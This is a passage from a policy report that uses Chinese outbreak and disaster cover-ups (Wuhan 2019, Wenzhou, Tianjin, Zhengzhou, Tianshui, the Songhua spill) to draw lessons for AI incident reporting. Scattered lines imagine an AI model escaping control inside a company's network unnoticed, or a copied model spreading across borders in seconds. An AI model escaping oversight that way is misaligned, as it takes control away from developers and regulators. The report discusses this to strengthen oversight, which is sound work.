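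These layers kept the number of reports manageable. During an outbreak of bird flu in 2013, the authorities let doctors report unexplained pneumonia without the committee's approval. Doctors reported 1,118 cases in five weeks, compared with 1,016 in the previous ten years. Laboratories could not keep up, so the authorities required the committee's approval again. Xiang and colleagues estimated that full reporting would produce hundreds of thousands of cases a year. A system for reporting near misses in AI would face the same choice. If it accepted every odd result from every AI laboratory, regulators would receive more reports than they could review, but if companies filtered the reports first, regulators might never receive an important one.

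Senior officials were nevertheless confident. In July 2019 more than 8,200 officials took part in an online drill for an imported disease. Gao Fu, the director of the Chinese Center for Disease Control and Prevention (China CDC), said that year that there would never be another SARS incident, because the surveillance network worked so well. Xiang and colleagues published their findings in September, about three months before the first patients in Wuhan.

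### Wuhan, December 2019 to January 2020

Much of what outsiders know about the network's failure comes from a 2020 New York Times investigation, which the NZ Herald republished. The investigation drew on leaked documents, interviews and reporting by Chinese journalists.

On 16 December 2019, Ai Fen, the head of the emergency department at Wuhan Central Hospital, noticed a patient with a high fever that medication did not bring down. Similar patients appeared at other hospitals, many of them linked to the Huanan seafood market. On 27 December, a senior doctor at the city's main hospital for infectious diseases saw seven of them and warned that they might be contagious. Local disease control offices had counted 25 cases by 30 December, but none had been entered in the reporting network.

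Some doctors later said they had not known how to report a disease that was missing from the standard list, although the category for unexplained pneumonia was meant for such cases. The investigation found that a more important cause was hospitals' habit of checking with local health officials before reporting a troublesome infection, apparently to avoid surprising or embarrassing the city's leaders. This time the officials kept the cases out of the system. Dali Yang, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, told the newspaper that the officials had clearly chosen not to use the system and were trying to solve the problem within the province. Earlier that month, a deputy director of the provincial disease control centre had urged colleagues to make Hubei first in the country for the quality of its disease reporting.

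The news got out in several ways on 30 December. Wuhan's health commission sent hospitals two urgent directives about the pneumonia, and someone posted them online. Ai sent a colleague the photo of a diagnostic report and was later accused of spreading rumours for it. Li Wenliang, an eye doctor at Ai's hospital, told a chat group of former classmates that seven people connected with the market had SARS. In a second message, translated by Human Rights in China, Li wrote that tests had confirmed a coronavirus and that its type was still being identified.

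Gao Fu also found out from the internet. "Everyone saw it," he told the New York Times, in an account carried by The Japan Times (2020). Late that night the National Health Commission, China's health ministry, ordered experts to travel to Wuhan in the morning. Hours later ProMED, an alert service for health professionals, sent a bulletin to readers around the world. National officials therefore learned of the outbreak only shortly before foreign doctors did, and from much the same leaks.

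On 31 December, the experts arrived, and officials in Wuhan decided to close the market. The city also published its first notice about the outbreak, which the commission says it ordered. China's government informed the WHO's Beijing office the same day, according to the NZ Herald. But according to the WHO's later timeline, the office found the city's notice online, and Chinese officials answered its questions on 3 January.

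On **3 January**, hospitals finally entered some of the first cases in the network. But a district official told the doctor who handled reports at Wuhan Central Hospital that this was a "special contagious disease" and should be reported only when superiors gave notice. Wuhan's health commission also began counting patients only if they had visited the market or been in close contact with someone who had. The police made Li sign a letter of reprimand.

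The same day the National Health Commission told laboratories to hand over or destroy their samples of the virus and not to publish findings without approval. It later gave biosafety as the reason. By then laboratories in Wuhan, Guangzhou and Beijing had already produced genetic sequences, as Dali Yang (2026) notes in *Will China Respond to the Next Novel Infectious Disease Better?*

**4 to 17 January.** For most of the first half of the month, officials in Wuhan said there were no new confirmed infections. Zeng Guang, a national epidemiologist who visited on 9 January, was told that the illness resembled seasonal flu and that none of several hundred contacts had fallen ill. On 11 January a research team in Shanghai released the virus's genome without official permission, which allowed laboratories abroad to start developing tests. Cases then appeared in Thailand and Japan. Experts from Hong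 Kong and Taiwan who visited Wuhan in mid-January asked pointed questions about particular patients.

Wuhan announced 4 new cases on 18 January, 17 the next day and 136 the day after. A new team of national experts finished its visit to Wuhan on 19 January and told senior officials in Beijing that the situation was grim. On 20 January one of its members, Zhong Nanshan, a doctor who had become famous during SARS, announced on state television that the virus was spreading from person to person. The authorities locked down Wuhan on 23 January.

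The delay led to more infections. One study, with an author from Wuhan's disease control centre, estimated that aggressive action a week earlier could have cut infections by two-thirds. Another estimated a 95% reduction had China acted three weeks earlier. Both estimates assume that the government would have taken drastic steps on much less evidence, which is doubtful even if every doctor had reported on time.

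### The inquiry into Li Wenliang's case

Li caught the virus and died on 7 February 2020. Public anger was so great that the National Supervisory Commission, the state's top anti-corruption body, decided the same day to send investigators to Wuhan.

The investigators published their report on 19 March. According to China Daily, they found that Li had not meant to disturb public order. They also found that the police should not have summoned Li or handled the case as they did (Cui, 2020, *Li Wenliang police summons 'not appropriate', special investigation says*). Within hours, the Wuhan police apologised and withdrew the letter of reprimand. Taiwan News reports that a deputy police chief received a demerit and the officer who had issued the reprimand received an admonition.

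This correction was real but narrow. The investigators also found that Li had not verified the information before sending it and that it did not match the facts at the time, according to a news report archived in News Sniffer's *Chinese inquiry exonerates coronavirus whistleblower doctor*. So they cleared Li because of his good intentions, and did not say that doctors may warn one another before they are certain. China Media Project's *Reclaiming Doctor Li* (2020) read the investigators' report as an attempt to claim Li for the Party and stop people from treating him as an opposition hero.

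The apology also came eleven weeks after the reprimand, too late to help anyone speak up about the outbreak. An AI engineer deciding whether to warn colleagues would know that the police might punish the warning at once and that any vindication would come months later.

### How long each audience waited

Doctors or health staff noticed something unusual in the middle of December in both outbreaks, which makes the delays easy to compare.

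| Event | SARS | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors or local health staff notice an unusual illness | Mid-December 2002 | 16 December 2019 |
| National health officials know | By 20 January (5 weeks) | 30 December (2 weeks) |
| The WHO knows | About 7 February (8 weeks) | 31 December (2 weeks) |
| Local officials tell the public | 11 February (8 weeks) | 31 December (2 weeks) |
| National authorities admit how serious it is | 20 April (18 weeks) | 20 January (5 weeks) |

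By this measure, China disclosed both the outbreak and its severity to the public about three to four times as fast in 2020 as in 2003. This supports the more favourable view of China's response. Michael Swaine (2020), a specialist in Chinese security policy, concluded that the central authorities had generally followed their crisis procedures, with the major exception of early reporting.

But the direct reporting network had little to do with the improvement. National officials heard about the outbreak in two weeks because of leaked documents and chat groups, and they would have heard later if hospital staff had been more obedient. Social media had made it harder to keep an outbreak secret, as text messages had begun to do in 2003. An AI failure known only to a few people under confidentiality agreements would not leak so easily.

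### Concealment, secrecy and uncertainty

China's leaders mostly blamed local officials. They dismissed two health officials and then the Party secretaries of Hubei and Wuhan. In February 2020, Xi Jinping called the epidemic a major test of the system of government and said that some places had responded with confusion and reversed policies within a day. According to Dali Yang, Xi's remedy of fixing weak links and closing loopholes drew attention away from the political pressures that had led officials to hold back the news. Feng Zijian, a deputy head of China CDC, was also fairly frank. The China Project's *Cover-ups and mess-ups in Wuhan* (2020) quotes him as saying that Wuhan's health commission had not activated direct reporting "that expeditiously". Feng co-wrote the study that had found 335 unreported patients in Anhui.

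Local concealment explains the last two weeks of December well. Wuhan's officials knew about the cases and had a system for reporting them, but did not use it. Shao Yiming, a virologist at China CDC, said that they seemed to expect the outbreak to fade away, as bird flu usually did. If so, when deciding whether to conceal the cases, they would have seen little chance of exposure because they expected the outbreak to end soon.

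The weeks after 30 December are harder to blame on Wuhan alone. National officials knew about the outbreak by then and had experts in the city, and they restricted the laboratories. Under the version of the Infectious Diseases Law in force in 2020, the national health ministry also controlled the announcement of outbreaks, and provincial health departments could announce them only with its authorisation. Wuhan's mayor, Zhou Xianwang, complained on state television in late January that the city had been unable to release information until it received permission. Zhou had an obvious interest in saying so, but he described the law accurately.

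In 2003, secrecy rules and the approaching legislative session kept SARS out of the news even after the Ministry of Health knew about it. Huang compared the two outbreaks in *China's Public Health Response to the COVID-19 Outbreak* and found a similar pattern of cover-up and inaction, but thought that local leaders had played a larger part in 2020.

Officials also faced real scientific uncertainty. In February 2003 China CDC's chief virologist announced, after examining just two samples, that chlamydia bacteria caused SARS. Canada also struggled to control the disease, despite having a free press and a good health system. In Wuhan, even the people who raised the alarm were partly wrong, because they thought the patients had SARS. And since the outbreak centred on an animal market, the infections could well have all come from animals, without any spread between people.

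But officials created some of the uncertainty themselves. The counting rules of 3 January excluded most patients who had never been near the market, and these patients would have been the best evidence of human-to-human transmission. The official figures therefore showed little sign of it, so the experts who relied on them saw less reason for alarm. Other evidence did not reach national experts. According to Good Authority, a joint team from the province and the city had found on 30 December that several members of one family were infected. The experts would probably have recognised the danger sooner if they had seen that report.

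The same thing could easily happen with an AI failure. If a company counted an incident as a loss of control only when the model had reached the outside internet, it might truthfully tell a regulator that it had recorded no losses of control, even if a model had escaped control inside the company's own network.

### Repairs since 2020

The most important legal changes took five years. The National Health Commission published a draft revision of the Infectious Diseases Law in October 2020, the cabinet approved a version in July 2023, and the legislature passed it on 30 April 2025. A new Public Health Emergency Response Law followed in September. Dali Yang attributes much of the delay to the "zero-COVID" policy of lockdowns and mass testing, which lasted until late 2022. While the policy was in force, officials were busy running it and the government's reputation rested on its success, which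 made it awkward to examine the mistakes in Wuhan.

The revised Infectious Diseases Law took effect in September 2025 and the Public Health Emergency Response Law in November. Together they deal with most of what went wrong.

| Problem in Wuhan | Rule since 2025 |
|---|---|
| Some doctors did not know how to report an unknown disease | Hospitals must report new or unexplained infectious diseases online within two hours |
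| Officials told doctors to wait for permission | Nobody may interfere with a report, and officials who do so can face discipline |
| A mistaken warning could lead to punishment | People who report are not liable if investigators find no outbreak, and those who report a new disease promptly can receive a reward |
| The city could not announce an outbreak on its own authority | County and higher disease control departments must promptly publish the disease's name, its spread and the number of cases |
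| Officials waited for proof before acting | Local governments may impose the strictest controls before the cause is known, if they tell the next level up |

The protection for mistaken reports is the clearest gain for people in Li's position, though it might not have covered Li himself. Both laws protect reports, and the channels they describe are official ones such as the online network, hotlines and disease control offices. A message to former classmates or a photo sent to a colleague may not count as a report. Someone who deliberately spreads false information about an outbreak can still be fined up to 1,000 yuan, and the rumour offences still apply. A doctor in Li's position could now warn the authorities much more safely, but would have little more protection when warning other doctors.

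Doctors also have careers to protect. A hospital that conceals an outbreak can be fined up to 100,000 yuan and, in serious cases, lose its licence. But a hospital director who depends on the city government for funds and promotion may fear the city more than the fine, and a young doctor may fear the director.

Some newer measures are meant to avoid this problem by relying less on any one person's decision to report. The revised law calls for systems that automatically collect diagnoses and test results from hospitals. Surveillance rules issued in December 2025 add other signals, including visits to fever clinics, online sales of medicines and public discussion. Provinces must run hotlines and apps that anyone can use to report a possible outbreak, and in February 2026 the national disease control administration announced rewards for the first person to report a major one. These changes resemble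 the switch to automatic air-quality monitoring.

Dali Yang thinks China would probably handle the next new disease better than it handled COVID-19. He expects the greatest improvement in the middle and later stages of an outbreak. The first days are still the hardest, because local disease control offices remain part of local government and reporting bad news to superiors can still damage an official's career.

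The reporting articles of the two laws also do little to keep foreign governments informed. They specify whom a hospital or county must inform inside China but do not mention the WHO. China has a separate duty under the International Health Regulations, a binding agreement among WHO members, to notify the WHO of outbreaks that could become international emergencies. The national government decides whether to notify, so a faster domestic reporting network would alert it sooner without obliging it to tell anyone abroad sooner.

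AI regulation in China is now roughly where disease control was in 2004. Companies have a website for reporting incidents and short deadlines for doing so, but the leniency in the CAC's Measures does not cover employees who raise mistaken warnings. Doctors in Wuhan had a form that would have reported their patients' cases to Beijing almost immediately, but they waited for permission to fill it in. An engineer who saw a model behaving strangely would probably also ask a manager before reporting it.

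## Accidents in Wenzhou, Tianjin, Zhengzhou and Tianshui

Officials in Wuhan could keep the first COVID-19 cases quiet for two weeks because few people outside the hospitals knew about them. Officials can't hide a train falling off a viaduct or an explosion at a port, but they can still hide how many people died, what went wrong and who was responsible. Investigators later published reports on four such accidents, so we can compare officials' first statements with what turned out to be true.

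### How investigations start and what they can do

The State Council's *生产安全事故报告和调查处理条例* (2007), a regulation on accidents at work, sets the basic rules. The number of victims largely determines who investigates. A county handles an accident that kills one or two people, a city handles three to nine deaths, and a province handles 10 to 29. The State Council, or a ministry it authorises, handles accidents of the top grade, which include any that kill 30 or more. A higher government may also take over any case from a lower one if it sees a need.

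The threshold of 30 deaths gives companies a reason to underreport them. In March 2013 a gas explosion killed 36 miners at the Babao coal mine in Jilin province, but the company reported 28 deaths. According to China Labour Bulletin's *Coal mine found to have concealed numerous deaths and accidents* (2013), the company hoped to avoid an investigation by the State Council. Mining Monthly's *Chinese mine officials 'lied' about blast death toll* reports that a whistle-blower told the provincial authorities about the missing deaths.

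A road tunnel fire in Fujian province killed at least 26 people on the night of 4 December 2026, a toll just below the threshold. Xinhua's *State Council to oversee probe into east China's deadly tunnel fire* (2026) reports that a national work safety office will "oversee" the investigation, which is less than running it. If the toll reached 30 within seven days of the fire, the regulation would let the central government take over.

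The investigation team includes safety regulators, police, disciplinary officials and the trade union, and it must invite prosecutors to take part. No organisation or person may refuse its requests for documents, and the company's managers must stay available for questioning. If an AI incident killed people, the developer would presumably have to hand over its logs. The 2007 text sets a fine of 1 million to 5 million yuan for a company that conceals an accident or withholds evidence, at least ten times the fine for failing to report under the Data Security Law.

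Investigators can tell the public nothing for six months without breaking any rule. The team has 60 days to submit its report and can get 60 more, not counting time spent on technical tests. The government then has 30 days to approve the report and can take another 30. Meanwhile, team members may not release information without their leader's permission. The government must eventually publish the outcome, except for anything that is secret by law, but the regulation sets no date for this.

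Some AI failures would fall outside this system. The regulation excludes accidents in defence research, nuclear accidents and pollution. A county may let a company investigate its own minor accident if there were no casualties. The central or local government can order an investigation into a harmless accident with a bad "social impact", but a model's escape from control inside a laboratory would have no such impact while the escape stayed secret.

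### Wenzhou, July 2011

On the evening of 23 July 2011, lightning disabled signalling equipment near Wenzhou, a city in eastern China, and a high-speed train ran into the back of another on a viaduct. Four carriages fell more than 20 metres. The collision killed 40 people. Passengers were posting on Weibo within minutes, so the Ministry of Railways, which both ran and regulated the trains, could not keep the crash secret.

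A timeline in Xin's *Wenzhou train crash 'due to design failures'* (2011) shows that by the day after the crash, the railway minister had apologised, the railway ministry had dismissed three regional officials and the State Council had appointed investigators. But workers at the site also broke up a damaged carriage and buried it. The ministry's spokesman said this firmed up muddy ground for the rescue equipment. Many Weibo users thought the ministry was burying evidence, and they grew angrier when rescuers found a two-year-old girl alive after officials had said there were no more survivors. Crews dug up the carriage within days.

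In directives that leaked at the time, propaganda officials told the media to use official information, avoid the question of cause and look for moving stories, such as people giving blood. Many newspapers ignored the directives for most of a week.

On 28 July Premier Wen Jiabao visited the crash site and promised an open investigation. The same day, according to Railway Gazette, the new head of the regional railway bureau admitted that a design flaw had left a signal green when it should have turned red, and the institute that designed the system apologised. The public therefore had the basic technical explanation five days after the crash. The next evening propaganda officials ordered a much stricter halt to coverage, and editors pulled pages they had already laid out. LaFraniere (2011), in *Design Flaws Cited in Deadly Train Crash in China*, wrote that the online outrage died down only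 after the authorities had suppressed it.

The full report came out on 28 December. Three weeks earlier, Caixin Global's *Wenzhou Train Crash Investigators Still Debating Culprit* (2011) cited a Chinese magazine's explanation for the delay, that investigators could not agree on whether to blame the signal manufacturers or the management. An AI failure could easily lead to a similar dispute between a model's developer and the company that used it.

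Claims Journal's *China Blames 54 Officials for Bullet Train Crash* (2011) says that the rules required publication of the crash report by 20 November and that even state media criticised the delay. That date is 120 days after the crash, the 2007 regulation's limit for submitting a report to the government. The government then had up to 60 days to approve it, so the investigators may have met the legal deadline even though the public considered the report late.

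The report was fairly frank. Yang and Cao (2012) describe it as 50 pages of technical figures, operating errors, names and penalties, intended to win back public trust, though Railway Gazette found that it lacked some technical details. It blamed serious design flaws in the signalling, bad management and poor handling of a lightning strike, and held 54 officials responsible. According to Shine's *54 officials punished for deadly bullet train crash*, it also faulted the ministry for failing to release information in time.

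The Wenzhou accident is the most similar of the four to a failure in a leading Chinese AI system. High-speed rail was a prestige project that Claims Journal compared to China's manned space programme, and the fault lay in complex equipment that outsiders could not inspect. The central government still let investigators publish their finding that the technology was defective, which suggests that Beijing might admit a fault in a technology it is proud of.

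The comparison between the Wenzhou train crash and an AI incident has limits. Beijing had removed the railway minister, Liu Zhijun, over corruption allegations months before the crash, so it could blame someone already out of office. Blaming an AI company that national leaders had just praised would be more awkward. The crash also happened in front of hundreds of passengers, when Weibo was new and censors were still learning to control it.

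### Tianjin, August 2015

Late on 12 August 2015, firefighters went to a container fire at a warehouse in the northern port of Tianjin without knowing what was in the containers. Two huge explosions followed within an hour. The final toll was 165 dead and 8 missing, and more than 100 of the dead were firefighters or police. *Preventing the Preventable*, a case study of the disaster, reports that 173 people died and hundreds of homes and businesses were destroyed.

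For several days officials could not tell residents what had burned or whether the air was safe. Only the company, Ruihai International Logistics, had a full inventory, and its site was in ruins. City officials held frequent press conferences but often had no answers, and state television stopped its live broadcast of some early ones when the questions began. Relatives of missing firefighters went to one conference to complain that the official count left out contract firefighters employed by the port.

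The CAC punished about 50 websites for spreading rumours or causing panic, and platforms closed or suspended more than 300 social media accounts. Some of the posts were plainly false, but officials were deleting claims about the chemicals and the death toll when they did not know the facts themselves.

Other information came out quickly. Four days after the explosions, an army general confirmed that the site had held hundreds of tonnes of cyanide, and JURIST (2015) later reported 700 tons of sodium cyanide. Xinhua published interviews in which Ruihai's owners admitted hiding their shareholdings and using official connections to get permits. Within about two weeks, police had arrested 12 people, including an employee of a firm that had allegedly helped Ruihai pass safety checks it should have failed. By then prosecutors had also accused 11 officials and port executives, including the head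 of Tianjin's transport commission, according to Regan (2015).

The State Council's report followed on 5 February 2016, the last Friday before the Chinese New Year holiday. AFP's *China calls for more than 120 to be punished over chemical blast* (2016) said the government had released it "quietly". The report blamed the explosions on dangerous goods that Ruihai had stored improperly or illegally. China Daily's *Over 120 blamed for explosions in Tianjin* (2016) reports that police had detained 49 people and that investigators wanted to discipline 74 more, including five of ministerial rank. According to The Maritime Executive, the report said government departments had widely flouted the rules but gave no details of the suspected crimes.

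The Maritime Executive's *49 Sentenced to Jail Over Tianjin Port Explosion* reports that courts sentenced 25 officials and 24 company managers, with punishments ranging from a year and a half in prison to a suspended death sentence.

Tianjin therefore suggests that the government would disclose little at first and more later. In the first week, when residents had to decide whether to leave, censorship was heavy and official information poor. Six months later, the government published a cause and a long list of culprits. The first week would matter much more for an AI failure that was still spreading. Like the firefighters, responders might also have to act without knowing what they were dealing with, because only the company knew what the system contained.

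### Zhengzhou, July 2021

On 20 July 2021, Zhengzhou, the capital of Henan province, received 624 millimetres of rain, almost as much as it usually gets in a year. Commuters filmed the water rising around them in a subway train, and people across China saw the videos that evening. City officials could still understate the death toll, even though they could not deny the flood.

More than a week after the July flood, Zhengzhou had reported only 97 deaths to its superiors, according to Sixth Tone's *Officials ‘Deliberately’ Hid Deaths During Henan Floods, Report Finds*. The city's final figure was 380 dead or missing. A European Commission relief bulletin gave the published toll for the whole of Henan province as 63 on 27 July, and the toll then rose to 99. DW reported that officials raised it to 302 dead and 50 missing on 2 August. Bloomberg's *China Says Local Officials Underreported Deaths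 in July Flood* says the sudden rise led residents to question the figures.

The State Council then ordered an investigation. The Japan Times (2021) reported that the Ministry of Emergency Management would lead it and that it would punish neglect of duty. The investigators said in Xinhua's *国务院调查组相关负责人就河南郑州“7·20”特大暴雨灾害调查工作答记者问* (2022) that they focused on Zhengzhou because about 95% of the deaths and most of the public controversy were there.

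The investigators' report, published late on a Friday in January 2022, found that Zhengzhou officials had concealed or delayed reports of up to 139 dead or missing people. According to a State Council summary, the officials failed to keep the required daily count and deliberately obstructed reports. Global Times reported that they concealed 116 missing-person cases between 25 and 29 July 2021 alone. Sixth Tone reported that the undercounting continued until provincial and central officials had pressed the city several times.

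Deliberate concealment probably explains only part of the rise in the toll from 97 to 380, because that is an increase of 283 and only 139 cases were concealed. Rescuers were also still finding bodies in flooded tunnels and villages.

Hundreds of families knew that someone had died, but each knew only about its own loss, and only the government could add the losses up. The concealment is still surprising under the simple model of exposure, in which a secret known to that many people should come out and a sensible official would report it. Some AI failures would be similar. If a medical model gave dangerous advice in 200 hospitals, each hospital might see one bad outcome and take it for an ordinary mistake.

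### Tianshui, 2025

The poisoning at Peixin Kindergarten in Tianshui, in the north-western province of Gansu, was less visible than a flood. A summary in Caixin Global (2025) says the kitchen began adding industrial pigments to meals in May 2024 to make the food look attractive to parents. Some of the pigment was more than 20% lead, according to a New York Times report quoted by China Digital Times. In May and June 2025, a Tianshui hospital altered the blood test results of at least two children from the kindergarten.

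The local authorities received a tip from the public on 1 July. State television reported the case two days later (Ma and Chen, 2025, *Gansu kindergarten faces additive probe after blood lead levels alarm parents*). By 8 July local investigators had identified the food as the source of the lead, and *8 held after children found with abnormal blood lead levels* (Ma and Zhou, 2025) reported eight detentions and more than 200 affected children.

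Many parents distrusted the local tests. Some took their children to hospitals in Xi'an, in the neighbouring province, and got sharply different results. CNN reported that Tianshui never published its own test results. According to a digest in Caixin Global (2025), 233 of the 251 children had abnormal lead levels, and the independent tests showed more lead than the authorities had reported.

The provincial government then took over the investigation, under the province's top leaders. China Daily reports that national experts joined it and that the State Council's food safety office sent a group to supervise. On 20 July investigators announced that the hospital had falsified results and that the provincial disease control centre had also produced incorrect results. MyJoyOnline quotes their finding that the person in charge of testing "seriously violated operating procedures". According to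 China Daily, 17 officials were under disciplinary investigation and 10 more faced other proceedings.

The province deserves credit for criticising a provincial agency in its report. The motive for the false data remained unclear. A Caixin commentary, quoted in The Star's *Chinese lead poisoning scandal raises fresh questions over local governance* (2025), raised pressure and profit as possible motives. A political scientist told the same newspaper that local officials "try to avoid taking responsibility".

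Parents exposed the false results because they could repeat the test elsewhere. Researchers abroad could check a developer's claims about an open-weight AI model in the same way, but not its claims about a private one.

### Two mining accidents in 2026

False information about an accident also appeared in 2026, after a gas explosion struck the Liushenyu coal mine in Shanxi province on 22 May while 247 workers were underground. Associated Press' *Coal mine gas explosion in China kills 90 people, state media say* (2026) says state media first reported 8 deaths and then 90. By that night officials had cut the figure to 82, Fortune (2026) reported. The county head blamed the chaos and the company's unclear count of its workers, according to The National (2026).

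This looks more like confusion among officials than a cover-up, which would be unlikely to produce a figure that was too high. But the company's numbers were wrong even before the explosion. 王's *82人遇难2人失联* (2026), a video report for Beijing News, says that twice as many people were underground as the publicly posted number. Safety experts told China Daily (2026) that falsified monitoring data might have contributed to the disaster. Similarly, if an AI company had misdescribed its systems to regulators, they would start from false records after an incident, even if everyone then told the truth.

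The State Council had investigators working on the coal mine explosion within a day, according to Xinhua's *State Council vows to thoroughly, uncompromisingly probe coal mine explosion* (2026). In July the authorities began investigating the region's top mine-safety official for corruption, according to ABC News' *China investigates mine-safety official for corruption after deadly gas explosion* (2026).

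Nine days after the Liushenyu explosion, a hillside in Huize county, Yunnan province, collapsed on people mining phosphate illegally and killed five of them. China Daily's *Two officials falsified time of Huize mine accident* (2026) reports that the heads of two county departments agreed to give the time of the accident as 4:30 a.m. instead of 2:30. The county sent the false time to its superiors. Investigators from the city of Qujing found that the police had received an emergency call at 2:58.

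The likely motive was the reporting deadline. The 2007 regulation gives each office two hours to pass a report upward, so recording the accident as two hours later than it was could make a late report look punctual. Companies could evade the CAC's deadlines in the same way, because the evidence of when a company discovered an incident is in its own messages, and there may be no emergency call to check them against.

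In Huize, the regulation gave the case to the city because five people died. If only two had died, the county whose officials had falsified the time would normally have led the investigation.

### The four accidents compared

The table gives times from the accident itself, except for Tianshui, where they run from the tip on 1 July 2025.

| Accident | First public notice | Roughly honest toll | Published cause | Who forced the change |
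|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wenzhou, 2011 | Same night | Within a week | 5 days for the signal fault; 158 days for the full report | Passengers, Weibo users and journalists, then the premier |
| Tianjin, 2015 | Same night | About a month | 177 days | Families and journalists, then central investigators |
| Zhengzhou, 2021 | Same day | 13 days for most of it; 185 days for the final figure | 185 days | Residents, then provincial and central officials |
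| Tianshui, 2025 | 2 days | 7 days | 7 days for the pigment; 19 days for the false tests | Parents, then the province |

The Tianshui row gives too favorable a picture, because the hospital had altered its first results a month or two before the tip, and the children had been eating the pigment for more than a year.

In all four cases, people outside the government created the pressure, but a higher level of government had to act before the facts became official. The parents in Tianshui had better test results than the city, yet they could not question the hospital's staff or seize its records.

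The central government usually took five or six months to publish a full explanation. A similar wait seems a reasonable estimate for an AI failure with many victims, with a partial explanation in the first week if the public is angry enough. A foreign government could read the published report, but probably too late to protect its own users.

### Whom investigators spare

The investigations led to punishments for many people, including some senior officials, but they tended to place the fault below the level of government that had ordered them. In Zhengzhou the most senior official to take the blame was the city's Party secretary, Xu Liyi, who also sat on the province's top Party committee. Xinhua's *Zhengzhou Party chief demoted over deadly flood* (2022) reports the finding that Xu had failed to carry out the decisions of the central leadership. The State Council's summary adds that city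 officials had neglected the province's instructions. These findings imply that the orders from above were sound and that only the city had failed.

The make-up of an investigation team can also protect people from blame. After a mountainside collapsed in Chongqing in July 2026, the State Council appointed a team to examine the whole response. *China's State Council launches investigation into Chongqing mountain collapse* (蔺, 2026) lists the Chongqing government, which presumably directed much of that response, among the team's members. The work-accident regulation requires investigators to have no direct stake in the accident, but this was a natural disaster. Local officials may have information the team needs, but they may also steer it away from their own mistakes.

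After an AI failure, investigators would probably be free to blame the developer, the company that used the model and the city officials who supervised them. They would find it much harder to conclude that national policy had pushed companies to adopt AI too quickly.

### The cover-ups that worked

These accidents are well documented because any attempt to hide their details failed. Successful cover-ups go unreported, so a collection of known cases makes concealment look harder than it is. If officials tried to hide ten accidents and three came out, the public record would include only the three failed cover-ups.

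Some investigations uncover deaths that were never reported. When the State Council's team examined the Babao mine, it found that the company had routinely concealed accidents and deaths for two years. The team was there because of two large explosions in three days, and without them the earlier deaths might never have come to light. Reported deaths also cluster just below official ceilings, which suggests that others are concealed.

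A smaller case from Henan is closer to what might happen in an AI laboratory. In July 2023, falling rock killed one worker and injured another at a gold mine that had stopped production. The company told nobody. The Shanzhou District government's *三门峡市陕州区申家窑金矿“7·23”片帮冒顶事故调查报告* (2023) records that the authorities began checking two months later, acting on a tip. Few people had been there, and the site was closed to outsiders. A laboratory's loss of control over a model would be even easier to hide, because there would be no death to explain to a family.

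## Incidents that affected other countries

A county or company has less control over the news when damage crosses a border or a foreign company has seen the evidence. In 2005 a chemical spill flowed towards Russia. In 2008 a New Zealand company learned that its Chinese partner was selling poisoned baby formula, and in 2021 a French company asked the US government for help with a Chinese nuclear reactor. In each case the dates show roughly when foreigners found out and whether that changed what Chinese officials did.

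### The Songhua River, 2005

On 13 November 2005, an explosion at a petrochemical plant in Jilin, a city in north-eastern China, killed at least five people and sent about 100 tonnes of benzene, nitrobenzene and aniline into the Songhua River. The river flows past Harbin, a city of about 4 million people, and then joins the Amur on the Russian border. According to UNEP's *The Songhua River Spill* (2005), by UN environmental experts who visited that December, the slick moved at only 1 to 1.5 kilometres an hour, so everyone downstream had time to prepare if they were warned.

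Factory officials denied that any chemicals had reached the river. According to *Positive Spillover?* (Green 2009), factory and local officials apparently tried to deal with the spill without telling Beijing, and released water from a reservoir to dilute it. The national environmental regulator, SEPA, knew about the spill by 18 November, when it ordered the authorities in the next province to start testing the water, but it did not warn the public.

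On 21 November, Harbin announced that it would cut off the city's water for maintenance. Few residents believed this, and some thought the city was expecting an earthquake. The Christian Science Monitor's *Chinese decry toxic coverup* dates the first official admission of very high benzene levels to 23 November, ten days after the explosion. It also mentions claims that the central government knew early and asked for silence to keep the public calm. Those claims remain unconfirmed, but SEPA's order shows that at least one central agency knew five days before the admission.

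Sources disagree about when China told Russia about the river pollution. According to *La gestion du bassin versant de l'Amour entre Chine et Russie* (Duchesne, Mercier-Kurbanova and Lasserre, 2008), China did not inform Russia until 24 November. At a press conference that day, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman said that China had already informed Russia "several times" (Scoop, *Pledge to Minimize River Pollution Impact on Russia*). UNEP did not verify when the contacts began.

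Any earlier message from China to Russia can't have contained much information. China Daily's *Toxic water of polluted river reaches Harbin* (2005) reports that on 23 November Russia's environmental agency was still trying to find out which chemicals were in the water. The agency thought the chemicals could reach the Russian city of Khabarovsk by 26 November, but they arrived more than three weeks after that.

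The slick entered the Amur on 16 December, 33 days after the explosion. If Russia first heard about the spill on 24 November, it had 22 days' warning instead of a possible 33. Six of the 11 days lost came after SEPA had ordered the tests, so local concealment explains only about half of the delay.

Twenty-two days' warning gave Russia enough time to prepare. OCHA's *People's Republic of China/Russian Federation* (2005), a UN situation report, estimated that about a million people lived in the affected part of Russia. It describes Russian authorities checking wells, flying in activated carbon and planning to raise bottled water production from 75 to 1,525 tons a day. Pollution in the Amur was lower than the authorities had feared. A copied AI model or a computer worm could cross the same border in seconds, so an 11-day delay would leave no warning time.

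Once the spill was public, China cooperated more than its early silence suggested. According to Eurasia Daily Monitor's *China's Chemical Spill Irritates Relations with Russia*, the foreign minister apologised to Russia's ambassador on 26 November, and the two countries agreed to open a hotline. SEPA informed the UN the same day. Chinese and Russian experts tested the water together, and China built a temporary dam at Russia's request to protect Khabarovsk's drinking water. But a Russian official complained on 28 November that China's information about the slick's movement was unreliable, and SEPA refused UNEP's request to bring a public health expert.

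SEPA's head, Xie Zhenhua, resigned in early December. Green writes that people generally understood that Xie had inherited the crisis from regional officials who had tried to cover it up. Xie returned in 2006 as deputy head of the national planning agency, a more powerful position, so the penalty did not last long.

In February 2006, China and Russia agreed to monitor their shared rivers jointly, exchange information regularly and plan for emergencies, according to China Daily (2006). That August, a chemical plant in Jilin province polluted a tributary of the Songhua. The Khabarovsk authorities had to ask for information, according to Eurasia Daily Monitor's *Russia Concerned by China's Chemical Pollution*. China replied that the plant had discharged about 10 cubic metres of waste and that none had reached the Songhua. Duchesne and colleagues put the amount at 100 tonnes, roughly ten times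 as much. In September, Russia's emergencies minister said that news of spills still tended to arrive late. The countries later negotiated a broader agreement on shared waters, which PortNews reported they would sign in January 2008.

### Melamine in baby milk, 2008

The New Zealand dairy company Fonterra owned 43% of Sanlu, a large Chinese dairy company. Some suppliers watered down milk and added melamine, an industrial chemical used in plastics. Melamine contains nitrogen, which food testers measured to estimate protein, so the diluted milk passed the test. The melamine caused kidney stones and sometimes kidney failure in babies.

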